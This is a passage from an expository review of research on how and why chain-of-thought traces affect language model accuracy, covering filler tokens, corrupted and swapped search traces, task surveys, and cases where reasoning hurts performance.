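A trace adds no new data about the world, so it isn't obvious why it should improve an answer. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, suggest that it helps because training text is local, with each document covering a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but perhaps neither page directly links France to its capital's climate. A model that first writes "Paris" can join two relationships it has often seen.

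They proved a version of this for a chain of variables in which the model only ever sees neighbouring pairs. Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1, B equals A 90% of the time, and C equals B 90% of the time. C then equals A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The theorem assumes that training also pulls every estimate part of the way towards an even split, so suppose the model has learned each link as 80% instead of 90%. Asked directly about A and C, which it has never seen together, it can only say 50%. If it goes through B, it gets

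0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

which is still too low, but much closer to 0.82.

Prystawski and colleagues trained transformers of about 33 million parameters on artificial networks of 100 such variables. Each training sample gave the values of a group of neighbouring variables, but 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models then had to estimate one member of such a pair from the other. They did significantly better when they first wrote values for the variables in between, whether the experimenters or the models chose which ones. When they wrote values for the same number of irrelevant variables instead, their estimates were about as good as when they answered directly.

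The benefit also depended on the training data. When each sample contained nearly all the variables, models that wrote intermediate values did not do substantially better than models that answered directly. In another control, the samples grouped variables according to the structure of a different network, so variables that appeared together often had little influence on each other. Models trained on this data never learned reliable relationships that they could chain together. When two related variables had appeared together in local data, direct estimates were already almost perfect.

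Prystawski and colleagues averaged ten traces per estimate. With only one or two, the error was higher than for direct answers. In the example above, once a model writes a value for B, its estimate becomes either 0.8 or 0.2, and only the average over many traces comes to 0.68.

Training on local data with traces also required fewer tokens. After about 200 million, the model's estimates were as good as the direct estimates that a model trained on all the variables, including the test pairs, reached only after about 650 million.

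These results favor decomposition, because the later step uses a value that an earlier step wrote down, and irrelevant values did not help. But unlike in the depth theorems, more layers would not remove the obstacle, which is a lack of examples that connect A to C. Self-elicitation could also explain part of the result, since both links were already in the weights and the model did not combine them when given only the question.

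### Numbers that the model reads back

Prystawski and colleagues changed which variables the model wrote, while Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, changed the variables' values. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained open model from Alibaba, on two tasks whose intermediate results are easy to identify.

One task was long multiplication, with a trace that recorded every digit and carry. The other was to find the path through a grid of numbers with the largest total, moving only right or down. Dynamic programming solves this by writing the best total for each cell:

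| Grid | Best totals |
|---|---|
| 3 1 | 3 4 |
| 2 5 | 5 10 |

The last total is 10, which is the cell's own 5 plus the larger of its two neighbours, 4 and 5. The trace is the table of totals.

Models that learned to answer directly became less accurate when both numbers had three digits, and failed completely on larger numbers. With traces, accuracy was nearly perfect. Direct answers also failed on the grids as the number of intermediate totals grew.

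Zhu and colleagues then deleted the words from the multiplication traces (the grid traces had none), so that "3*1=3, digit 3, carry 0" became "3*1 3 0". Accuracy barely fell, and some models did better without the words. But the shortened traces still listed each operation, so they kept the procedure as well as the values.

The values could also be stored as vectors instead of ordinary digits. When a single special token carried each number this way, multiplication accuracy was almost identical, though accuracy on four-by-five grids fell by 9%. When one token had to hold two neighbouring totals, the model needed up to three rounds of comparing and adding between one token and the next, and it almost never got totals of more than two digits right. The decomposition account predicts such a limit on compression, because each pass can do only a limited amount of computation.

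To test whether the models used these values, Zhu and colleagues replaced one number in a trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In 8493 × 7, for example, they changed a carry from 2 to 4. The model then wrote 59471, which is what the procedure gives with the wrong carry, instead of the correct 59451. Of 9,999 replacements in four-digit multiplications, 7,383 (74%) led to the exact answer the altered trace implied.

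In about half of the 2,616 failures, the model took a shortcut. In one case, it ignored an altered carry while multiplying 7967 by 1000, apparently because it had learned to copy any number multiplied by 1. In most of the other failures, it made a mistake when adding the partial products or putting their digits together.

The success rate was higher on the grids, but some of those successes may be weak evidence that the model used the changed value. If the 4 in the small grid above became a 3, the correct total would still be 10, so a model that ignored the change would pass. In multiplication, some replacements changed the final result just before the answer, so the model only had to copy the new result.

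Even so, this is good evidence for decomposition in a trained model. Models with the same architecture could not learn to answer directly, so the written values were probably necessary for this model and this amount of training. A model may not need them in principle, since multiplication is in TC0.

### Dots that take the place of a trace

A model can also use the positions of a trace without using its text. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters to do this on a task called 3SUM. Given a list of short digit strings, the model has to determine whether there are three whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify because their first digits add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2) and so do their second digits (0 + 3 + 7).

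A trace can list the sum of every pair (11, 74, 28, 83, 37, 90), and the model can then look for a third string that brings one of these sums to zero. No pair sum depends on another, so the model can also compute them without writing them down, over a row of dots with one dot for each pair.

With lists of six strings, the model learned the task with or without dots. With lists of twelve, it got 66% right without dots, which is near chance, and 100% with them. The models without dots trained for 25 passes through the data and those with dots for only five, so too little training is unlikely to explain the difference.

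Pfau and colleagues also checked that the dots held useful results. They froze all but the final attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. With 60% of the dots, accuracy reached 98%. This makes sense because the model had about two dots per pair. In a control model that could solve its easier problems without dots, 2% of the dots were enough.

Learning to use the dots was difficult. The successful models trained on an even mixture of dots and written traces of pair sums, which demonstrated a parallel procedure. Models trained only on dots stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of fourteen, no better than models without dots. Other models trained on dots and traces of an adaptive procedure, which computed a second digit only if the first came to zero. In eight of nine runs, these models gained nothing from the dots, and in the ninth they barely used them.

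On a second task, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but the digits were scrambled and only the last input token showed how to unscramble them. The best runs scored 95.1% with a trace, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither. The filler repeated the scrambled input between dots, so it contained none of the unscrambled values in the trace.

Models can therefore do useful computation that doesn't depend on what the tokens say, at least for tasks whose steps don't depend on one another, which is where the padding theorems allow it. The difficulty of training suggests that a model won't learn to do this from ordinary explanations, which tend to be serial. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that in a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reinforcement learning on multiplication with freely written filler produced no benefit from filler at test time.

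### Search traces that a program can check

Pfau and colleagues removed the meaning from their traces. Valmeekam and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) kept the form of meaningful traces but paired them with the wrong problems. The task was to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 cells, and the traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm.

A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored. For each cell it records g, the number of steps from the start, and h, an estimate of the steps still to go. Here h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm repeatedly explores the open cell with the smallest g + h, adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, and stops when it explores the goal. The trace has one line for each time the algorithm finds a cell ("create") or explores one ("close").

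In a grid of two by two cells, with the start at (0,0), the goal at (1,1) and a wall at (1,0), a trace would look like this:

| Trace | Meaning |
|---|---|
| create 0 0 c0 c2 | The start is 0 steps from itself and at least 2 from the goal |
| close 0 0 c0 c2 | Explore the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c1 | Its only free neighbour is the cell above |
| close 0 1 c1 c1 | Explore that cell |
| create 1 1 c2 c0 | The cell to its right is the goal |
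| close 1 1 c2 c0 | Explore the goal and stop |

The answer, which they call a plan, is then "up, right".

A validator replays each trace the model writes. It rejects the whole trace if any line is malformed, enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't a neighbour, or explores a cell that is not on the open list or has already been explored. The trace must also reach the goal and lead to the plan the model gives, but neither the search nor the path has to be optimal.

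Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from random weights on 500,000 loop-free mazes made with Wilson's algorithm. On 1,000 new mazes of this kind, a model trained only on plans solved 10.0%, while one trained on correct traces solved 79.9%. Of the second model's correct plans, 97.7% came with valid traces.

In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, the model's apparent ability to search did not extend far beyond the trace lengths it was trained on, which ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range but only 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Only about half of its correct plans for the longer mazes followed a valid trace.

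A model that produces a correct plan after an invalid trace may still have used the trace. Errors accumulate over hundreds of operations, so a trace can be almost entirely correct and still fail validation. The validator marks a trace with one error as invalid, just as it does a trace that is complete nonsense.

### Traces from the wrong maze

The more telling experiment paired each training maze with a correct A* trace from another maze, which had different walls and a different start and goal. The plan at the end was still correct for the original maze. A model trained on this data solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, slightly more than the model trained on matching traces, even though none of the traces it produced were valid.

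Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second training set, modelled on the mazes used for Searchformer, an earlier maze-solving system. In these mazes, walls fill 30% to 50% of the grid at random and loops can occur. They tested all the models on these mazes and four other kinds. Mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, Kruskal's algorithm or depth-first search have no loops. Drunkard's Walk mazes look more like caves, because a random walk digs them out of solid wall.

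| Training mazes | Test mazes | Plans only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Wilson | Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Wilson | Depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Wilson | Drunkard's Walk | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Wilson | Searchformer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer | Wilson | Not reported | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Searchformer | Kruskal | Not reported | 44.6% | 51.0% |
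| Searchformer | Depth-first | Not reported | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Searchformer | Drunkard's Walk | Not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Searchformer | Searchformer | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |

The largest gap was on Drunkard's Walk mazes, where the second model solved 62.1% after training on correct traces and 95.4% after training on swapped ones. With different starting weights, the gap was smaller but in the same direction (66.3% and 87.8%). A different random assignment of traces to mazes gave 92.5%. This training set has no plans-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 95.4% depends on having a trace at all.

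Models trained on a mix of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either kind alone. With 50,000 Wilson mazes as training data, accuracy was 64.7% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. When all the traces were swapped, accuracy matched or exceeded the level with correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

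The dip may also show that the models trained on correct traces were using them. A model can learn to read the plan off the trace, or to ignore the trace and find the plan from the maze. With mixed data, neither approach works every time. If correct traces had been no more useful to the model than unrelated ones, mixing the two would probably not have done any harm.

Reliance on the trace could also explain why the models trained on correct traces did worse on unfamiliar mazes. A model that takes its plan from the trace fails when the trace is wrong. Across the five test sets, the second model produced malformed traces 31.1% of the time after training on correct traces, compared with 4.5% after training on swapped ones. A trace that has to fit the maze is presumably harder to write for a new kind of maze, whereas a trace about some other maze doesn't have to change.

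### Training by reward

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained these models further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. As in R1's training, the score depended only on the final answer, which here was the plan. They used 10,000 new mazes of the same kind that each model had already been trained on.

| Model and test mazes | Plans correct, before | Plans correct, after | Valid traces among correct plans, before | Valid traces among correct plans, after |
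|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy rose in all four cases, but validity rose only slightly in one and fell by almost half in another. The reward can evidently raise accuracy even when traces are invalid, and it doesn't reliably make them valid. In the model whose validity fell, the error that grew most was exploring a cell not on the open list. The model may have stopped following its search or begun skipping lines it no longer needed, and the validator counts either as a failure.

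The models trained on mixed data followed the same pattern. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on Wilson mazes was 82.5% for the model with a quarter of its traces swapped, 87.9% with half swapped and 91.2% with three quarters swapped. For the three-quarters model, the share of correct plans with valid traces fell from 30.3% to 13.2%.

### Trace length and difficulty

If a trace performs a computation, harder problems should need longer traces. In mazes, the number of operations A* requires is an exact measure of difficulty. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on correct traces from Wilson mazes on 100 grids with no walls. The model solved only five, and on some of the easiest grids it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

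On new Wilson mazes, the rank correlation between the lengths of the model's traces and the A* traces was 0.98, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On Searchformer mazes, it was 0.02. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data rather than how much computation it requires.

This is a fair warning against treating trace length as a measure of effort, but it is weaker evidence about what traces do. The Wilson model solved none of the Searchformer mazes and almost none of the empty grids, so its trace lengths there come from a procedure that was already failing. On the mazes it could mostly solve, length closely followed difficulty, as one would expect from a model that had learned to imitate A*. A test on unfamiliar mazes that the model can solve would provide better evidence.

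### Why an unrelated trace might help

The swapped traces show that a model can benefit from training on traces that don't derive its answer. Kambhampati, who co-wrote the study, favors a version of self-elicitation, but the swapped traces are poor evidence for it. In his formula, the added text is fitted to the task, whereas the study paired traces with mazes at random, so the model wasn't trained to fit its trace to the maze.

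A context can also elicit an ability or style of answering without being tailored to the problem, as "Let's think step by step" does. But the model must already have an ability or style that the question alone doesn't bring out. These models were trained from random weights on only one format of maze problem, so it is unclear what the trace could have elicited.

Extra computation is a more natural explanation. A trace of several thousand tokens gives the model several thousand more positions in which to work on the maze before it writes the plan. Training a model on dots of the same length as the traces would test this, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include that control. The results from Pfau and colleagues also give some reason to doubt the explanation, because their models learned to use dots only when other examples showed them a parallel procedure. Swapped traces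 don't show such a procedure for the maze being solved. But the maze models were about ten times larger than those of Pfau and colleagues, and the task was different.

The traces might instead help during training. Each swapped trace is a correct search of some maze, so predicting it teaches the model which cells are neighbours and how distance to a goal changes from cell to cell. A model trained only on plans gets far less training on the grid's structure. To separate this effect from extra computation, researchers could train a model on swapped traces and then make it answer without a trace. If accuracy stayed high, the benefit would have come from training. If accuracy fell sharply, the model would need the extra positions, or at least the format it had learned.

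An appendix to the maze study provides some evidence for an effect on training. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the search traces written as English sentences.

| Test mazes | Plans only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
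| Drunkard's Walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Searchformer | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

They describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, since fine-tuning on swapped traces greatly improves on the original model, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But fine-tuning on plans alone also improves on it greatly. Compared with plans alone, swapped traces add half a point on Searchformer mazes, do considerable harm on Drunkard's Walk mazes, and bring no gain on the others, while correct traces add 21 points on depth-first mazes. If unrelated text helped mainly by providing more room to compute, swapped traces might be expected to help somewhat here too, at least on the depth-first mazes, where there was room for improvement.

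The results fit better with the idea that swapped traces teach a new model things about grids that a pretrained model already knows or can learn quickly from plans. They don't prove this, because the larger model differs in several ways, and Valmeekam and colleagues note that it may already have been trained on maze problems. The results also show that a transformer can learn to solve most Wilson mazes without a trace. Writing the plan still provides some serial computation, since the model writes one move at a time and can read its earlier moves.

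### How both results can be true

In the multiplication experiments, changing one digit of a trace usually changed the answer to match. In the maze experiments, replacing every training trace with an irrelevant one did not hurt performance. These results are compatible because Zhu and colleagues altered traces after the model had learned to rely on them, while Valmeekam and colleagues replaced them before training.

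The same difference may explain why irrelevant variables did not help in the study by Prystawski and colleagues. Their models were trained on samples in which the listed values carried information about one another, and nothing in that training prepared them to use irrelevant values for extra computation. Extra computation would also have been of limited use, because the models had not seen the two test variables together in training.

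Researchers could compare the maze models with the multiplication models directly by altering one cell in the trace of a model trained on correct traces and checking whether the plan changes to match. The dip with mixed traces suggests that it often would. The same edit should leave the plan unchanged in a model trained on swapped traces.

The tasks differ too. Qwen-2.5-1.5B could not learn to multiply large numbers without writing partial results, whereas Qwen3-8B learned to solve mazes from plans alone. A model doesn't need a useful trace if it can find another way to the answer. Finding one should become harder as a problem requires more steps that depend on one another.

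Grade-school word problems can test this, because the number of operations can increase while the kind of problem stays the same. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on swapped traces did better than expected from results with filler, but worse than models trained on correct traces. The accuracy gap between the two groups of models widened sharply as the number of operations grew.

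## Surveys of which tasks benefit from a trace

The main explanations also predict gains from a trace on different tasks. If a trace helps mainly through decomposition, gains should be concentrated in tasks with many steps that depend on one another. If it helps mainly through self-elicitation, gains should also appear in tasks where the difficulty is to recall a fact, read the question the right way or answer in a suitable style. Researchers can test this by running ordinary language models on dozens of tasks and comparing the gains, but they can't test it with small models trained on a single task.

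*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is a large-scale survey of which tasks benefit from a trace. It appeared just as the first reasoning models did, so its results describe models that write a trace because they are prompted to.

### Gains by type of task

Sprague and colleagues first collected published results. Of 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, 516 mentioned chain-of-thought at least twice, and 110 of those compared a trace with a direct answer for the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons. When a paper reported results for several prompts, they used the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct prompt, so a badly worded direct prompt is less likely to have inflated the gains.

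The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path in a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, including commonsense questions, translation and text classification, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. These are the averages without worked examples in the prompt:

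| Type of task | Direct answer | With a trace | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (inferences from ordinary text) | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The differences were larger in individual cases. With a trace, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.5% to 85.4% on the word problems of GSM8K but fell from 74.9% to 68.5% on the everyday questions of CommonsenseQA.

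The average for mathematics probably understates the gain, because the category includes GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on it with or without a trace, about the same as guessing.

Models also had more room to improve in mathematics than elsewhere. The trace removed about 36% of the errors in mathematics, 20% in symbolic tasks, 16% in knowledge, 5% in soft reasoning and 4% in commonsense. By this measure mathematics still benefits most, but knowledge is close to symbolic tasks, which might seem to support the self-elicitation explanation.

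However, much of the gain on knowledge questions came from questions involving calculation. These include questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Sprague and colleagues divided the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response, and those with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain. The business questions that benefited often involved sums of money.

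However, the equals sign can come from the model's answer as well as the question, so a question about inflation enters the mathematical group if the model writes an equation while answering it. The split therefore can't separate questions that required a calculation from those where the model did one unnecessarily.

### Planning a solution and executing it

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits a natural and widely accepted formal system. For example, 12 × 4 is symbolic, but the question of where on a river you could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day is not. The decomposition account needs a slightly different distinction, based on how many steps depend on earlier ones, because a formal problem may have fewer such steps than an everyday one.

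MuSiQue, for example, consists of questions that combine several facts, such as "What is the capital of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin?" A trace did not improve overall performance on it. Sprague and colleagues suggest that a trace adds little when the steps are easy. The depth theorems are compatible with this, since two or three sequential lookups may fit within the layers of one forward pass.

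"To CoT or not to CoT?" separated planning from execution to find out which part of the work a trace helps with. In one problem, someone reports a crowd of 48 people, which overstates the true number by 20%. Planning turns this into the expression 48 / 1.2, and execution calculates the answer, 40. The models wrote their plans as Python programs for mathematics and as logical formulas for logic problems. They then either gave the answer at once or worked through the plan in steps. In a third version, a separate program executed the plan.

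Models had to work through the steps to get strong results, with or without a formal plan. For many datasets and models, writing a plan and then answering immediately did not produce most of the gain. In most settings, the separate program did better than the model working through the steps itself.

This is the survey's best evidence for decomposition. A plan restates the problem and specifies a method, much as a useful prompt would, yet the models still needed to write the intermediate results. But during training, models may rarely see a program followed directly by its result, so the unfamiliar format could also have lowered accuracy.

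The same concern applies to mathematics in general. People usually write out their working before the answer, and developers train models to do so too. Telling a model to answer at once prevents it from using this familiar style, so part of the measured gain from a trace may come from the direct prompt making the model perform worse. A large gain on mathematics could arise because the model uses values stored in the trace, or because the trace lets it answer in the style it has learned.

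One dataset suggests that both can matter. In MuSR Team Allocation, a model reads a story about a group of people and assigns them to jobs. Without an example in the prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 55.2% right when answering directly and 48.8% with a trace. Adding one example that contained only the answer left direct accuracy at 54.4%, while adding one with the steps written out raised accuracy with a trace to 90.0%. Sprague and colleagues think the example made the complicated final step clearer. To reach 90%, the model evidently needed both the written steps and a prompt that brought out the right ones.

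### Tasks where a trace does harm

Models do worse on some tasks when they write out steps. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for such tasks in psychology and chose six on which people do worse when they think in words. Writing out steps made models clearly worse on three of them.

In the first task, a model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and has to decide whether a new string follows the same rules. In the second, it sees a face and has to find the same person among five pictures of faces that all fit one verbal description. In the third, it has to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belongs to. One feature predicts the group 80% of the time, while the licence plate identifies each vehicle exactly. The model goes through the list repeatedly, with its earlier guesses and the correct answers in the context, until it gets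 every vehicle right or reaches 15 rounds.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, trace | Claude 3 Opus, direct | Claude 3 Opus, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings (chance is 50%) | 87.5% | 64.4% | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Faces (chance is 20%) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Vehicles (rounds needed) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 |

Liu and colleagues tested eight models on the strings with and without a trace, and seven did worse with one. All six models tested on the faces also did worse with a trace, although one of those six drops was not statistically significant. The largest reported loss was 36.3 points on the strings, from 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly to 57.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview. These are different models, so the trace may not explain the whole gap.

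On the vehicle task, GPT-4o with a trace stayed at about eight correct out of ten, the same as the imperfect rule achieves, even though the context contained the right answer for every plate. When Liu and colleagues explicitly told it to match licence plates, the trace no longer lowered its accuracy. The trace had apparently led the model to look for a general rule when it only needed to look up an answer.

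Extra computation alone doesn't easily explain why a trace sometimes makes answers worse, since more passes shouldn't make a model prefer the worse method. Self-prompting explains it easily, because a trace can elicit a bad way of answering as well as a good one. Breaking up the computation can also explain some losses, if the model writes a wrong intermediate result and then relies on it.

Another of the six tasks produced a large gain that decomposition does not obviously predict. The model judges whether "If A then it is always the case that B" is inconsistent with a second sentence, which is either "A, but it is not the case that B" or just "It is not the case that B". Only the first is inconsistent with it, because it also asserts A. On sentences from one dataset, GPT-4o got 53.2% right directly, about the same as guessing, and 93.9% with a trace. Liu and colleagues attribute such gains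 to the logic that models have already learned. A problem this short probably doesn't require many stored values, so the trace may mainly have helped the model use that knowledge. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did better than GPT-4o without a trace, fell from 73.2% to 68.2% with one.

Liu and colleagues chose tasks where they expected a trace to do harm, so their results don't show how common such harm is. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 results from the experiments by Sprague and colleagues, and none had a larger average loss than their own 50. Psychology was therefore a good guide to where traces fail, at least for these models.

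### Step-by-step prompts for reasoning models

Reasoning models write a trace without being asked, so a prompt that asks for one has less to add. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. They asked each question 25 times with an instruction to answer directly and 25 times with "Think step by step."

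Among models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a statistically insignificant 4.4% for GPT-4o mini. Among reasoning models, it raised average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt also made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer to respond.

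This shows that asking for a trace has become less useful, but not that the trace itself has, because a reasoning model can write its usual trace under either instruction. Meincke and colleagues also found that many models without built-in reasoning write some steps by default, and that asking them for steps made little difference.

When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered each question 25 times, the share it got right every time fell by 17.2% with the step-by-step prompt, although average accuracy generally rose for models of its kind. A single attempt at each question would not have shown this drop. Both changes can occur together if a trace helps with hard questions but causes occasional mistakes on easy ones. Suppose a trace raises one question from 5 correct answers out of 25 to 15, and lowers another from 25 to 24. Average accuracy on the two questions rises from 60% to 78%, but the model no longer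 gets the second one right every time.

### The same model with its trace on and off

Many newer models let the user switch the trace off, so the same model can be tested with and without it. The gains remain large in mathematics. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B scored 63% on the AIME 2024 competition problems with its trace on and 24% with it off.

But switching the trace off doesn't remove all the written steps. Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per answer with the trace off, compared with 11,394 with it on. When a language model judged the outputs of three Qwen3 models, it found implicit reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers written with the trace off. The comparison is therefore between more written reasoning and less, so it may understate how much the model depends on written steps.

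The broad pattern from 2024 has mostly held up. According to a summary in *Post-Reasoning* (2026), the OptimalThinkingBench test found that extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but helps little or not at all in 72 domains. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the trace on and off. Most were more accurate with it on, especially on FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. Accuracy also rose on SimpleQA, whose single-fact questions leave little to break up.

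In *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026), reasoning versions of the open model OLMo consistently beat ordinary versions at recalling information and keeping track of changing states, often by large margins. The reasoning and ordinary versions also differ in their training, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of traces than a comparison within one model would be.

Newer models still do worse with a trace on some tasks. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus controlled agents, thinking improved perception and planning but significantly reduced success at navigation and precise alignment. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means, but hurt on some trick questions and questions about everyday physics, where the first answer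 was sometimes right. The gain on speakers' meaning fits self-elicitation, since those questions require reconsidering a literal reading rather than storing partial results.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that on questions about what other people believe or intend, models fail more often when they deliberate longer. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced these failures, which suggests that some of the extra text was harmful and that the correlation doesn't only reflect models writing more on questions they find hard.

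A trace sometimes brings no gain because the model already does the task almost perfectly. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Gemma4-31B was close to perfect on four tasks that involve the letters in a string, both with and without thinking. Qwen3.6-27B did worse at recognising palindromes with thinking than without it, although a person would check a palindrome letter by letter. The number of steps a person needs is therefore a poor guide to whether a model needs a trace.

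How much a trace appears to help also depends on the measure. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted how individual people had answered a survey. Thinking changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, but in one setup it raised the correlation between Qwen 3's predictions and the real answers from 0.504 to 0.590.

### What a small average can hide

An average gain in accuracy is the net effect of the questions a trace helps and the questions it harms. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports the two separately for models that judge which of two answers is better. On the reasoning questions, thinking and non-thinking judges were both right 79.85% of the time and both wrong 1.86% of the time. Only the thinking judge was right on 16.58%, and only the non-thinking judge on 1.72%. Accuracy therefore rose by 14.86 points, but the trace changed whether the judgment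 was right on 18.3% of the questions.

A trace can help a lot on some questions even when average accuracy barely changes. Suppose a trace raises accuracy by 60 points on 50 of 1,000 commonsense questions and lowers it by 2 points on the other 950. The model would gain 30 correct answers and lose 19, so average accuracy would rise by 1.1 points, close to the 0.9 that Sprague and colleagues measured for commonsense. The 50 questions might require several dependent steps, or the trace might help the model retrieve something it learned in training.

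## Removing, corrupting and replacing the trace

To find out whether a trace stored a value the model needed or helped it recall something it had learned, researchers keep the question fixed and change the text between the question and the answer. An average over many questions can't distinguish these two roles. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) compares five conditions. A question from an algebra test illustrates them: if 30% of a population own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four, what percentage of the population have at least four?

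| Condition | Text before the answer |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | None |
| The model's own trace | Whatever the model writes |
| Correct trace from outside | 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.30 |
| Minimally corrupted trace | 20% of 30% is 0.20 × 0.30 |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | A remark about the weather, or dots |

Comparing the model's answers with its own trace to its direct answers shows only how much the trace helps. Corrupting the trace tests whether the model uses it to break up the computation, in which case the answer should change from 7.2% to 6%. Replacing the trace with irrelevant text of the same length tests whether the extra computation helps regardless of what the text says.

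Replacing the model's trace with a correct one from another source tests whether the text has to suit the model, which the self-elicitation explanation suggests but the decomposition explanation does not. The experimenter has to end the replacement trace before the result, because otherwise the model only has to copy the answer.

Isolating self-elicitation would require helpful text that contains no value or fact from the problem, and none of the five conditions provides it. Boman, who reports no experiments, also warns that an effect on accuracy shows only that the answer is sensitive to the change, not that the altered part was the only cause of the original error.

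### Wrong examples and wrong traces

Wei and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison in 2022. Replacing the trace with dots, or putting the reasoning after the answer, left accuracy about the same as with no trace. Writing only an equation helped just on easy problems. They also read 50 traces that had led LaMDA to wrong answers. In 46%, the trace was almost right, with one slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The other 54% contained serious misunderstandings. The single slips fit decomposition, which predicts that one slip can spoil the answer. But Wei and colleagues chose these traces because the answers were wrong, so the sample can't show how often a model recovers from a slip.

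Other early experiments put the errors in the solved examples at the top of the prompt. *Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) found that the equations and similar patterns in the examples hardly needed to be correct. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang et al., 2022), examples with invalid reasoning still gave more than 80% of the performance of valid ones. The steps' relevance to the question and sensible order mattered more. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) found that illogical examples helped about as much as logical ones on a set of hard tasks.

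The content of the model's own trace could still matter despite these results, because an example in the prompt concerns a different problem. Suppose the example is about tennis balls and contains the false line 5 + 6 = 13. If the model is then asked about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6, it can imitate the format and write 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, without using the 13. The wrong example has led the model to write a trace, which can then store correct values. To test decomposition, an experimenter has to change a value in the model's own trace.

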